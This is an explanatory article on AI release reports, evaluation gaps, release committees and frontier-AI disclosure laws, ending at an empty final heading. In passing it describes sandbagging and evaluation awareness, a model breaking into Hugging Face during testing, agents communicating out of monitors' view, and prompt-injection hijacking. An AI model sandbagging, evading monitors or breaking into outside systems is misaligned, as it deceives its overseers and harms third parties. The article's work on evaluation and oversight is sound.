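# AI release reports that list what was not tested, and committees that can delay a release

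## What a release report is and who decides on a release

A release report is the document an AI developer publishes alongside a new model. It covers what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for, the test results, and what the developer has done to limit harm. OpenAI and Anthropic call their reports "system cards", while other developers use "model cards" or "model reports". Someone inside the company has usually already approved the release by the time outsiders read the report. Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which are the rules they follow in making that decision. Some companies also have a release committee, a group with formal authority to delay or stop a release.

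### From a two-page card to a long report

The format goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by a team working mostly at Google. It proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model attach a record of one to two pages. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and the documentation for such systems, if any, gave buyers little warning. The proposed card had nine sections, from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats.

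Model cards had a place for untested factors from the start. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to list the factors that could plausibly affect performance and the factors they had measured, and to explain any mismatch. Their sample card, for a smile detector, lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. It gives results only for gender and age because the public set of celebrity photographs used in the test had no labels for the rest. The caveats section includes a warning that it "does not capture race or skin type", and that other researchers had found errors related to these factors.

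In a 2024 analysis of a large number of model cards, summarised in *MetaGAI* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues had partly expected this. They wrote that the quality of a card depends on the integrity of the people who fill it in, and they doubted that a standard format could be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term.

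The system card came a few years later. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, the first was possibly the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and the card for GPT-4 followed in March 2023. A model card describes the model itself, while a system card also covers how the developer deploys it, including safeguards and security policies. The documents have grown longer to cover this much larger subject. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. The earlier pages cover refusals, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, health advice, false statements, misaligned behaviour and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, with separate sections for tests by two external evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

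### From finished training to launch

The account below follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, because it spells out who hands what to whom. Other companies' policies share the broad steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists thorough testing, a timetable for tests, and internal and external oversight among the shared elements. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so details may change.

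Staff may start using a model soon after it finishes training, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts a stage of internal deployment between research and external deployment. Before its public release, the model has to go through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how far they get.

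Such a trial is expensive, and developers often start with something cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview from an industry body, describes the usual options. A developer can check whether the new model scores lower on standard tests than an older model that it already judged safe enough. If it doesn't, the developer can test for one skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, such as hands-on laboratory work. Developers use the full simulation for models that seem to have removed every such obstacle. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, with score levels set in advance as warning signs. Where the results leave doubt, it adds "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) or laboratory studies.

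A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. For example, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. The company still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release.

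The test results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything about the tests that should affect how people interpret the results. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive before deciding.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

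| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
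| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Does AI research better than any human scientist, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Roughly, a High rating means that the model makes an existing route to severe harm considerably worse, and a Critical rating means that it may open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) had four levels, and only a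 model that scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on could be released.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no model at the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity. By November, the company had two more Critical models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, with Astra also High for self-improvement.

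Once a model has crossed a threshold, the advisory group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model, such as a monitor that blocks requests for help with growing a pathogen. The report describes each plausible route to severe harm, the safeguards on that route and the evidence that they work. It also estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, such as the chance that a skilled attacker gets past both the model's refusals and the monitor. In 2023 OpenAI planned to measure residual risk by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. By 2025 it called that approach flawed and had switched to testing each safeguard separately.

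The advisory group then recommends launching, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited launch. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them.

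Who does the testing is currently a little unclear. The 2023 framework gave the job to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI does not promise to publish either internal report. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The public gets the release report. For major launches, OpenAI promises that its published findings will cover the scope of the testing, the results in each area, the reasoning behind the decision to launch, and, if the model is above High, the safeguards. OpenAI may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The company wrote a companion document, the *Frontier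 Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. It adds a commitment to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

### Finding nothing and not testing

A release report may contain no sign that a model can help somebody attack a power grid either because the model failed the developer's tests for this ability or because nobody tested for it. The two cases can look much the same, particularly in a long report, but only a failed test is evidence that the model lacks the ability.

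A hypothetical calculation shows how much the strength of a test matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that the model has a dangerous ability, and that a good test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If that test comes back clean, the chance drops to about 5%. If a weak test that detects the ability only 30% of the time comes back clean, the chance drops to about 15%. With no test, it stays at 20%. (For a prior chance p and a detection rate d, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd), and not testing is the case where d is zero.) A clean result from the weak test therefore leaves the chance closer to where it would be with no test than with a good one. For this reason, the term "evaluation gap" covers any capability, risk or condition of use that nobody tested or that somebody tested too weakly to support a conclusion.

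The model can also lower the detection rate. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. For example, a coding agent might notice that the company files look fake and behave more carefully than it would in a real office. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately underperforms, for example by giving a wrong answer to a virology question it could answer correctly, to keep its score down. Neither requires a very advanced model. OpenAI has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and its examples for the lowest tier include a model that can tell it is being evaluated if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed. Where sandbagging is a concern, the 2025 framework calls for elicitation that overcomes it or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

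Some evaluation gaps follow from a company's own rules on which risks to track. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of its four risk categories. The 2025 version of its rules dropped it, and in 2026 the company described its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, arguing that monitoring after release often suits the problem better than testing before it. That may well be right, but the lack of a persuasion rating in a 2026 system card does not mean the risk is low. OpenAI has a better reason for the gap on nuclear weapons, a subject it points out nobody can fully study outside a classified setting.

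A developer's own staff can make the same mistake. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The lack of an alarm therefore gave staff no information about the model's behavior.

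Besides "no" and "we didn't look", a developer can honestly answer that it could not rule a capability out. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It settled on the Critical rating only weeks later, after more tests. OpenAI says it has taken this kind of precaution before, treating a model as over a threshold without direct evidence because it could not show that the model was under it. Under that policy, the developer bears the consequences of a missing or weak test, but the policy only works if somebody says openly that the evidence is missing.

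### Why the report and the committee need each other

A release report cannot delay a launch by itself. A developer can list ten serious gaps in its testing, publish the list on launch day and release the model anyway, so outsiders learn about the gaps only when the model reaches users. Someone has to see the list before launch and be able to act on it, which is why some committees have the power to delay a release.

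The committee mostly knows what staff put in front of it. OpenAI's advisory group may ask for a deep dive or an outside opinion, but these powers are useful only if the group knows there is something to ask about. If the testers never tried the model with a tool that the finished product will include, and the Capabilities Report doesn't mention the omission, the group sees a low score and has no particular reason to object.

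OpenAI's Safeguards Report has to include "any notable limitations with the information provided", so the people who judge the safeguards should at least learn about weak spots in that information. The company's list of what it will publish includes the scope of the testing performed but has no matching item on limitations. Outsiders therefore have to work out for themselves what was not tested, which requires some idea of what a complete set of tests would have contained.

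## What the report should contain

Two documents cover most of what the writer of a release report needs, though there is no single agreed template. The best guide to the report as a whole is the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers can sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must write a "Safety and Security Model Report" for any model with systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For individual evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they revised after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

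### The model and the risks

The report should begin by naming the exact version of the model that the developer tested. A company may have several in the weeks before launch, such as an early snapshot, a nearly finished version that almost never refuses, and the final product with all its filters. Under STREAM, the writer has to state which versions were used in each test, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and whether the safeguards were on. If the developer tested only an earlier or different version, the writer should also estimate how much the released model's abilities differ. No established method exists for this. McCaslin and colleagues would accept a comparison of the two versions on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) where neither has reached the top score, or even a short description of the extra training. Earlier snapshots are often less capable,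 so without an estimate, a reassuring score may come from a weaker model than the one released.

Reporting results both with and without safeguards helps show what the safeguards achieve. The version without safeguards doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in an OpenAI report where the safeguarded model did better, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages the model's abilities. A developer that tests only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate the danger.

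The Code also requires the report to describe how the developer expects people to use the model, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. The report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. It should also list the tools in the finished product, since a model with web search or a code editor can do things the model alone can't.

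Next, the report should list the risks. Every signatory of the Code has to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories also have to look for further risks, in areas that range from privacy to the concentration of power. California's law has a narrower list. It covers single incidents that harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Election manipulation is not on that list, so a developer could have to give European officials an assessment of manipulation without having to tell Californians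 anything about it.

OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four European risks, but not for manipulation. A release report should state a gap like this directly and give the reason.

For each risk, the report should give a scenario that names the attacker, the route to harm and the ability the model would have to supply. One example in STREAM is a small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The scenario assumes that specialized laboratory work is a major barrier for many such groups. Knowing this, a reader can see why the developer tested advice on laboratory technique and why the test has little bearing on, say, a state weapons program.

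### How to report one evaluation

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human-graded and automatically graded tests, so a single test usually has to meet between 19 and 23. For each criterion, STREAM defines a minimum answer that earns half a point and a fuller one that earns a whole point.

For each test, the report should first describe what the test measures and which scenario it is relevant to. It should then give any scores that would be strong evidence that the model has the dangerous ability (a "rule-in" threshold) or lacks it (a "rule-out" threshold), and state whether the developer chose these scores before running the test. A low score on an easy test can be fairly convincing evidence that the model lacks an ability, but a high score may only mean that the developer needs a harder test. The report should also include at least one sample question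 with an answer, censored if necessary, and state whether the question is typical.

Next, the report should describe the test material, including the number of questions, the format of the answers, and who wrote and who checked the marking scheme. Format matters because a model can sometimes find clues to the right answer in a multiple-choice list. If the developer changed somebody else's test, the report must describe the change. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change could wrongly compare the result with scores on the original.

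Open-ended answers also need a grader. For human graders, the report should state how many there were, what qualifications they had, whether they knew which answers came from the model, and how often they agreed with each other. For an AI grader, it should name the model and describe its instructions and any comparison of its grades with those of human experts. Researchers have found that AI graders can favor answers from models in their own family.

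The report should next cover elicitation by describing what the testers tried and which safeguards were active. The results should include a representative score (such as the average or best), the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and scores under other conditions, such as without web search.

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how people do on the same questions. Some model reports describe a score as above the human average without specifying which humans. STREAM requires a description of the people, how the developer recruited them, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's. The description should also cover what the developer did to get their best work, since bored or badly paid experts could make a model look stronger than it is. If a human comparison isn't feasible, the writer should explain why and offer a different comparison, such as with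 an earlier model.

The final group of criteria, on interpretation, can apply once to the whole report. It covers the overall conclusion, the evidence for it, what would disprove it, and what the developer expects of models in the near future. It also covers how long staff had to study the results before launch and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. These last two items take little effort to write, and readers can learn a lot from them. For example, a conclusion that staff reached in two days, over the objections of the company's own biologists, deserves less trust than one they reached in a month.

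Some of these details could help an attacker. The developer can give those to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, instead of publishing them, and include that body's statement about them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues don't deduct points for withholding details this way.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. It is a standard for benchmarks, and reports on expert red-teaming and trials with human novices need further details. None of its 28 criteria covers tests that the developer never ran, which is the most important limitation for finding evaluation gaps. A developer could report one virology test perfectly and never mention that it hadn't tested the model on chemical weapons.

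### A weak entry and a complete one

Suppose that the report on an invented model, Heron 2, contains this entry:

> We tested Heron 2 on a set of difficult virology questions. It scored 41%, which is below expert level, so we consider the risk low.

A complete entry for the same invented test might read:

> This test is for our novice scenario, in which one or two people with a biology degree and about $20,000 try to grow a known virus. Failed experiments stop many such people, so we tested whether the model can diagnose them. Before the test, we decided that a score below 35%, the average for biology undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability, and that a higher score would call for more testing. We used 120 of the test's 150 short-answer questions. The other 30 rely on photographs, which our testing software could not show to the model. Heron 2 accepts images,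 so we do not know how well it can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Three outside virologists wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and two others checked them. Our earlier model, Heron 1, graded the answers. Two virologists regraded 60 of them and agreed with its grades on 54. Appendix B has a sample question of average difficulty. We tested a version from March 3 that almost never refuses, with no filters. The released version had two more weeks of training and scores two points higher on a general science test. The model had web search and up to an hour per question. We tried four prompts and used the best. We did not train the model further on virology, as a well-funded attacker might. Heron 2 averaged 41% over five runs, which ranged from 38% to 44%. With only 120 questions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 49%. Without web search, the average was 34%.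 Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 46% on the same questions. We recruited them through two universities, paid them by the hour with a bonus for correct answers, and allowed web search but no AI models. Before we tested the model, twenty biology undergraduates had averaged 35% under the same rules. The model's average is above the 35% threshold, so this test does not rule out the ability. The experts' average falls inside the model's confidence interval, so we also cannot claim that the model is below expert level. We have therefore treated Heron 2 as able to help a novice, and applied the safeguards in section 5. We would change our minds if a laboratory trial found that novices did no better with the model than without it. One of our four reviewers thought the questions too academic to support any conclusion. Staff had nine working days between the results and the release decision.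 We expect our next model, due in about four months, to score between 50% and 60%.

Adding the missing details changes the short entry's conclusion from "low risk" to "apply the safeguards". The entry correctly reported a score of 41%, which is below the expert level of 46%, but the difference is too small for a test of this size to establish. Expert level was also the wrong comparison, because the people in the scenario are novices.

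The complete entry also lists two evaluation gaps, the photographs and the missing virology training, so a reader doesn't have to guess at them. The test still has weaknesses, such as grading by a model from the same family, which might have scored the answers too high. A reader can see this and discount the score a little, which wasn't possible with the short entry.

### Safeguards, external evaluators and residual risk

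Signatories of the Code must describe all their safeguards, including their limitations and how well they withstand deliberate attack. The Code gives the example that training a model on samples of bad behavior can make later instances harder to identify. Signatories must also compare the risk when the safeguards are on with the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

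An entry such as "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests" has much the same problem as the short Heron entry. The figure may well describe plainly worded requests, which a real attacker would disguise. A more useful entry would give the number of skilled attackers the developer hired, the hours they spent, the ways they found around the safeguards, and which of those still work.

The writer should also cover theft here, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy of the model that is run elsewhere. The Code requires developers to name the attackers that their security should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation.

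The Code requires the developer to include or link to any reports that external evaluators have made available, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The developer must also explain why it chose them, and either describe the access and resources it gave them or have them tell the EU's AI Office directly. A finding of "no evidence of dangerous ability" means much less after three days with a version that refuses harmful requests than after a month with one that doesn't. The Code considers at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and methods.

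A developer that used no external evaluators must justify this. One acceptable reason is that it looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The other is that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

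This exemption is sensible for a small, cheap model, but it can carry gaps in testing from one model to the next. A model that was on the market before the Code came out may serve as the reference model if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If nobody tested that older model for some ability, the comparison may not reveal the gap. A writer who relies on the exemption should therefore name the reference model and list what it was not tested for.

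Residual risk comes after all this because it depends on both the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards. Signatories have to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows anything from a single word such as "moderate" to numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Numbers can give a false impression of precision, but "moderate" alone is hard to dispute or check. A reasonable compromise is to give a rough range and explain what would change it.

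The estimate should include a safety margin, and the writer should state its size. Under the Code, the margin must account for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, the track record of similar assessments and the chance that safeguards fail. If a developer's danger line is 50% on some test and it adds safeguards at 45%, the margin is five points. That would be too small for a test as imprecise as Heron's, where the interval extends eight points either way.

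### The reasons for release

The Code requires developers to justify in detail why they accept the remaining risk, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how they made the decision. The explanation must cover whether anyone outside the company, such as external evaluators or governments, influenced the decision. A good explanation would also name the people who recommended the release and the person who approved it.

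The justification for release is usually either that the model can't do the dangerous thing, or that it can but safeguards will stop people from using it that way. The writer should state which argument applies to each risk, because different events would undermine them. The first argument fails if somebody finds a better way to draw out the model's skills, or if the developer connects the model to a powerful new tool. The second fails if somebody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards or steals the model.

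The conditions should be specific enough for an outsider to notice when one has been met. "We will reconsider if new information emerges" commits the developer to almost nothing. For Heron 2, a better list might include a published method that gets past the biology filter more than once in a hundred attempts, a version of the product that can operate laboratory equipment, and a leak of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). After launch, a committee can use this list to decide when to review the release again.

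### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of rules in Europe and the United States has a general requirement that developers list what they did not test, though the EU's Code comes closest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the state by that date.

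| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Which models | Models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
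| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The public, on the developer's website | The public, on the developer's website |
| What the public sees | A summary of the results and safeguards, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of external evaluators | Same as California |
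| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to officials | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Must the developer list what it did not test? | No general duty, but it must explain several kinds of uncertainty and limitation | No | No, but a state office can consider adding publication duties |

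The European report is by far the most complete, but most of it is never published. The AI Office receives it by launch, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version. That version must give the developer's reasons for releasing the model and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape.

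Several parts of the European report come close to a list of gaps. The developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, the limitations of its safeguards, any lack of external evaluators, and any use of the "similarly safe or safer" exemption. An official who reads this could work out much of what is missing. The public gets only the summary, which has to describe the results and safeguards only at a high level.

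The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers of reporting requirements. Every developer of a covered model must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks. They can put all of this in an ordinary system card. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, a test that a framework leaves out can easily be missing from the report too. Models trained with less than 10^26 operations are exempt, even if they are capable.

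Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as that is safe. A reader may therefore learn that a company withheld a result, but won't learn about a test it never ran. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This ban might apply to a company that implies it ran a test when it didn't, but it is less clear whether it would apply to one that doesn't mention the test at all.

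New York's amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies these rules almost word for word. Both states also require large developers to send officials confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. Only New York's law creates an office, within the Department of Financial Services, that can write regulations and consider further publication requirements. That office could probably require developers to list untested risks without a new law.

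A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, whether its redactions were proper, and whether its public statements about risk matched the verifier's findings, and would then publish a summary. This would help expose a company that skipped a test it had promised, but not one that never promised the test.

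### When to update the report

A release report can go out of date within weeks if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will update its reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident.

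For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers one unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have stayed materially the same since the last update.
- The company plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

These exemptions come from the Code, but OpenAI's wording is looser in places. The Code requires a developer to deliver an updated report at least every six months unless an exemption applies. OpenAI promises only to determine whether to update. The Code's first exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access available to it have stayed the same. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, it would let the company skip the six-monthly update for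 a model that had become more likely to deceive its users but no more capable. The general rule might still require an update if the change undermined the reasons for release.

The exemption for an upcoming model could matter a lot. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026 and had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. At that pace, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable after six months, and the regular check then stops applying to it even if many people still use it.

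Under the Code, developments outside the company, such as better testing methods or new reasons to doubt the old tests, can also be grounds for an update even if the model hasn't changed. When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Every update needs a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. In California and New York, a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

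## How to draw up the list of what was not tested

To find the gaps in its evaluations, a developer has to list what could go wrong and how people will use the model, and then check which combinations somebody tested. Rereading the test results won't reveal the gaps, because the results cover only the tests that somebody ran. The example here is again Heron 2, the invented model from the virology test above.

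### From two lists to a table

The rows of the table are risks. The four risks in the EU's Code are a sensible start, and the developer should add any others from its own safety framework. Reading rivals' reports is an easy way to find more. For example, harmful manipulation is one of four full risk domains in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but a developer that copied only OpenAI's three areas could easily neglect it.

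The columns are conditions of use, meaning anything about the real product that could change a test result. Heron 2 has five: the released version of the model, the tools and inputs in the product, tasks that last more than an hour, languages other than English, and safeguards both on and off. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's results on claude.ai, so tests on that site may overstate how well the model performs for a customer who uses it without those instructions. If one model becomes two products, each product needs its own columns. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for general use, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos.

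Staff should write both lists before testing starts, since afterwards they will tend to list whatever they happened to test. Each cell then gets one of four marks:

- "Tested" means that somebody ran a test under this condition that was strong enough to support a conclusion.
- "Partly" means that somebody ran a weaker test, for example on an earlier version or with only some of the tools.
- "Not tested" means that nobody ran a test, even if there was a good reason to skip it.
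- "Not testable" means that the developer couldn't run the test itself with any amount of time. The entry should name somebody who could.

Every cell starts as "not tested", and the team has to point to a specific result to change it. An inference from another model isn't enough. For instance, OpenAI did not separately test GPT-6 Luna, a small model, for Critical biological ability, because Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. That inference is reasonable, but Luna's cell should still be marked "not tested", with the inference given as the reason.

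Heron 2's table looks like this. "Hijacking" means that instructions hidden in an email or web page take over the model while it works for a user.

| Risk | Released version | Product's tools and inputs | Tasks over an hour | Other languages | Safeguards on and off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
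| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable | Not testable | Partly |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Tested |
| Loss of control | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested | Partly |
| Manipulation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Faster AI research | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
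| Hijacking | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Partly | Tested |

Of the 40 cells, 9 are "tested", 11 "partly", 16 "not tested" and 4 "not testable". Even these counts overstate how much was tested, because each cell covers only one condition. A customer might run a two-day task in Portuguese with web search and all the safeguards on. Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 combinations for each risk, or 256 for all eight. Nobody can test them all, so the developer should pick the combination closest to ordinary use and test that as a whole.

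### Seven reasons for a gap

The developer should next write down why each gap exists, because the reason determines what would close the gap. Seven reasons are common, and recent release reports and frameworks contain examples of each.

Sometimes evaluators run out of time to finish their tests. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its agentic tests of GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, in which the model would have used tools to work through tasks while monitors tried to follow what it was doing. The institute told OpenAI that limited testing time had also made its analysis less thorough. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether the model would succeed. Apollo Research had three days to test for deception and sabotage. A few more weeks would probably narrow both gaps.

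In other cases the evaluators test an earlier version. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. METR (2026) based its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Those observations are dated September 23, almost seven weeks before the release on November 9. Rerunning some of the tests on the released version would show whether the differences between versions affect the results.

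Weak elicitation is harder to specify. OpenAI says, as it usually does, that Astra's capability results are only a lower bound. That is true of nearly every capability test, so a reader learns little from it. A useful entry names what the testers didn't try, such as the extra virology training in Heron's case.

A test can also stop being useful, either because models score too high for it to distinguish between them (saturation) or because the answers may have been in the model's training data (contamination). OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for the High level in biology may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. This gap isn't very worrying, since OpenAI already treats Astra as High and applies the matching safeguards. The harder tests for the Critical level matter more now, but three of the four are new, and OpenAI calls its danger thresholds for them preliminary.

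Contamination may have affected one of Astra's cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, where the model scored 100%. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second version from flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%. The two scores use different measures, so contamination doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

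The developer has no test for some risks. OpenAI noticed during internal testing that agents working for the same user sometimes communicate with each other, but says that none of its published measurements capture this. OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. Before writing "no test exists", a developer should check whether somebody else has one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. A simulation can't show how many real people would change their minds, but a developer can compare the results from one model to the next.

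Other work, such as testing whether a model can help with nuclear weapons, requires access to classified information. OpenAI plans to discuss the assessment of nuclear and radiological risks with national security bodies, but gives no date. A government laboratory would have to do this testing.

Finally, a developer may withhold a result. OpenAI leaves information that could help attackers out of its public account of Astra's safeguards. It also used three detailed scenarios for biological and chemical attacks, which it showed only to selected outside parties. The list should mark what was withheld from the public separately from tests that were not run, or readers may assume that nobody did the work.

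### The published list

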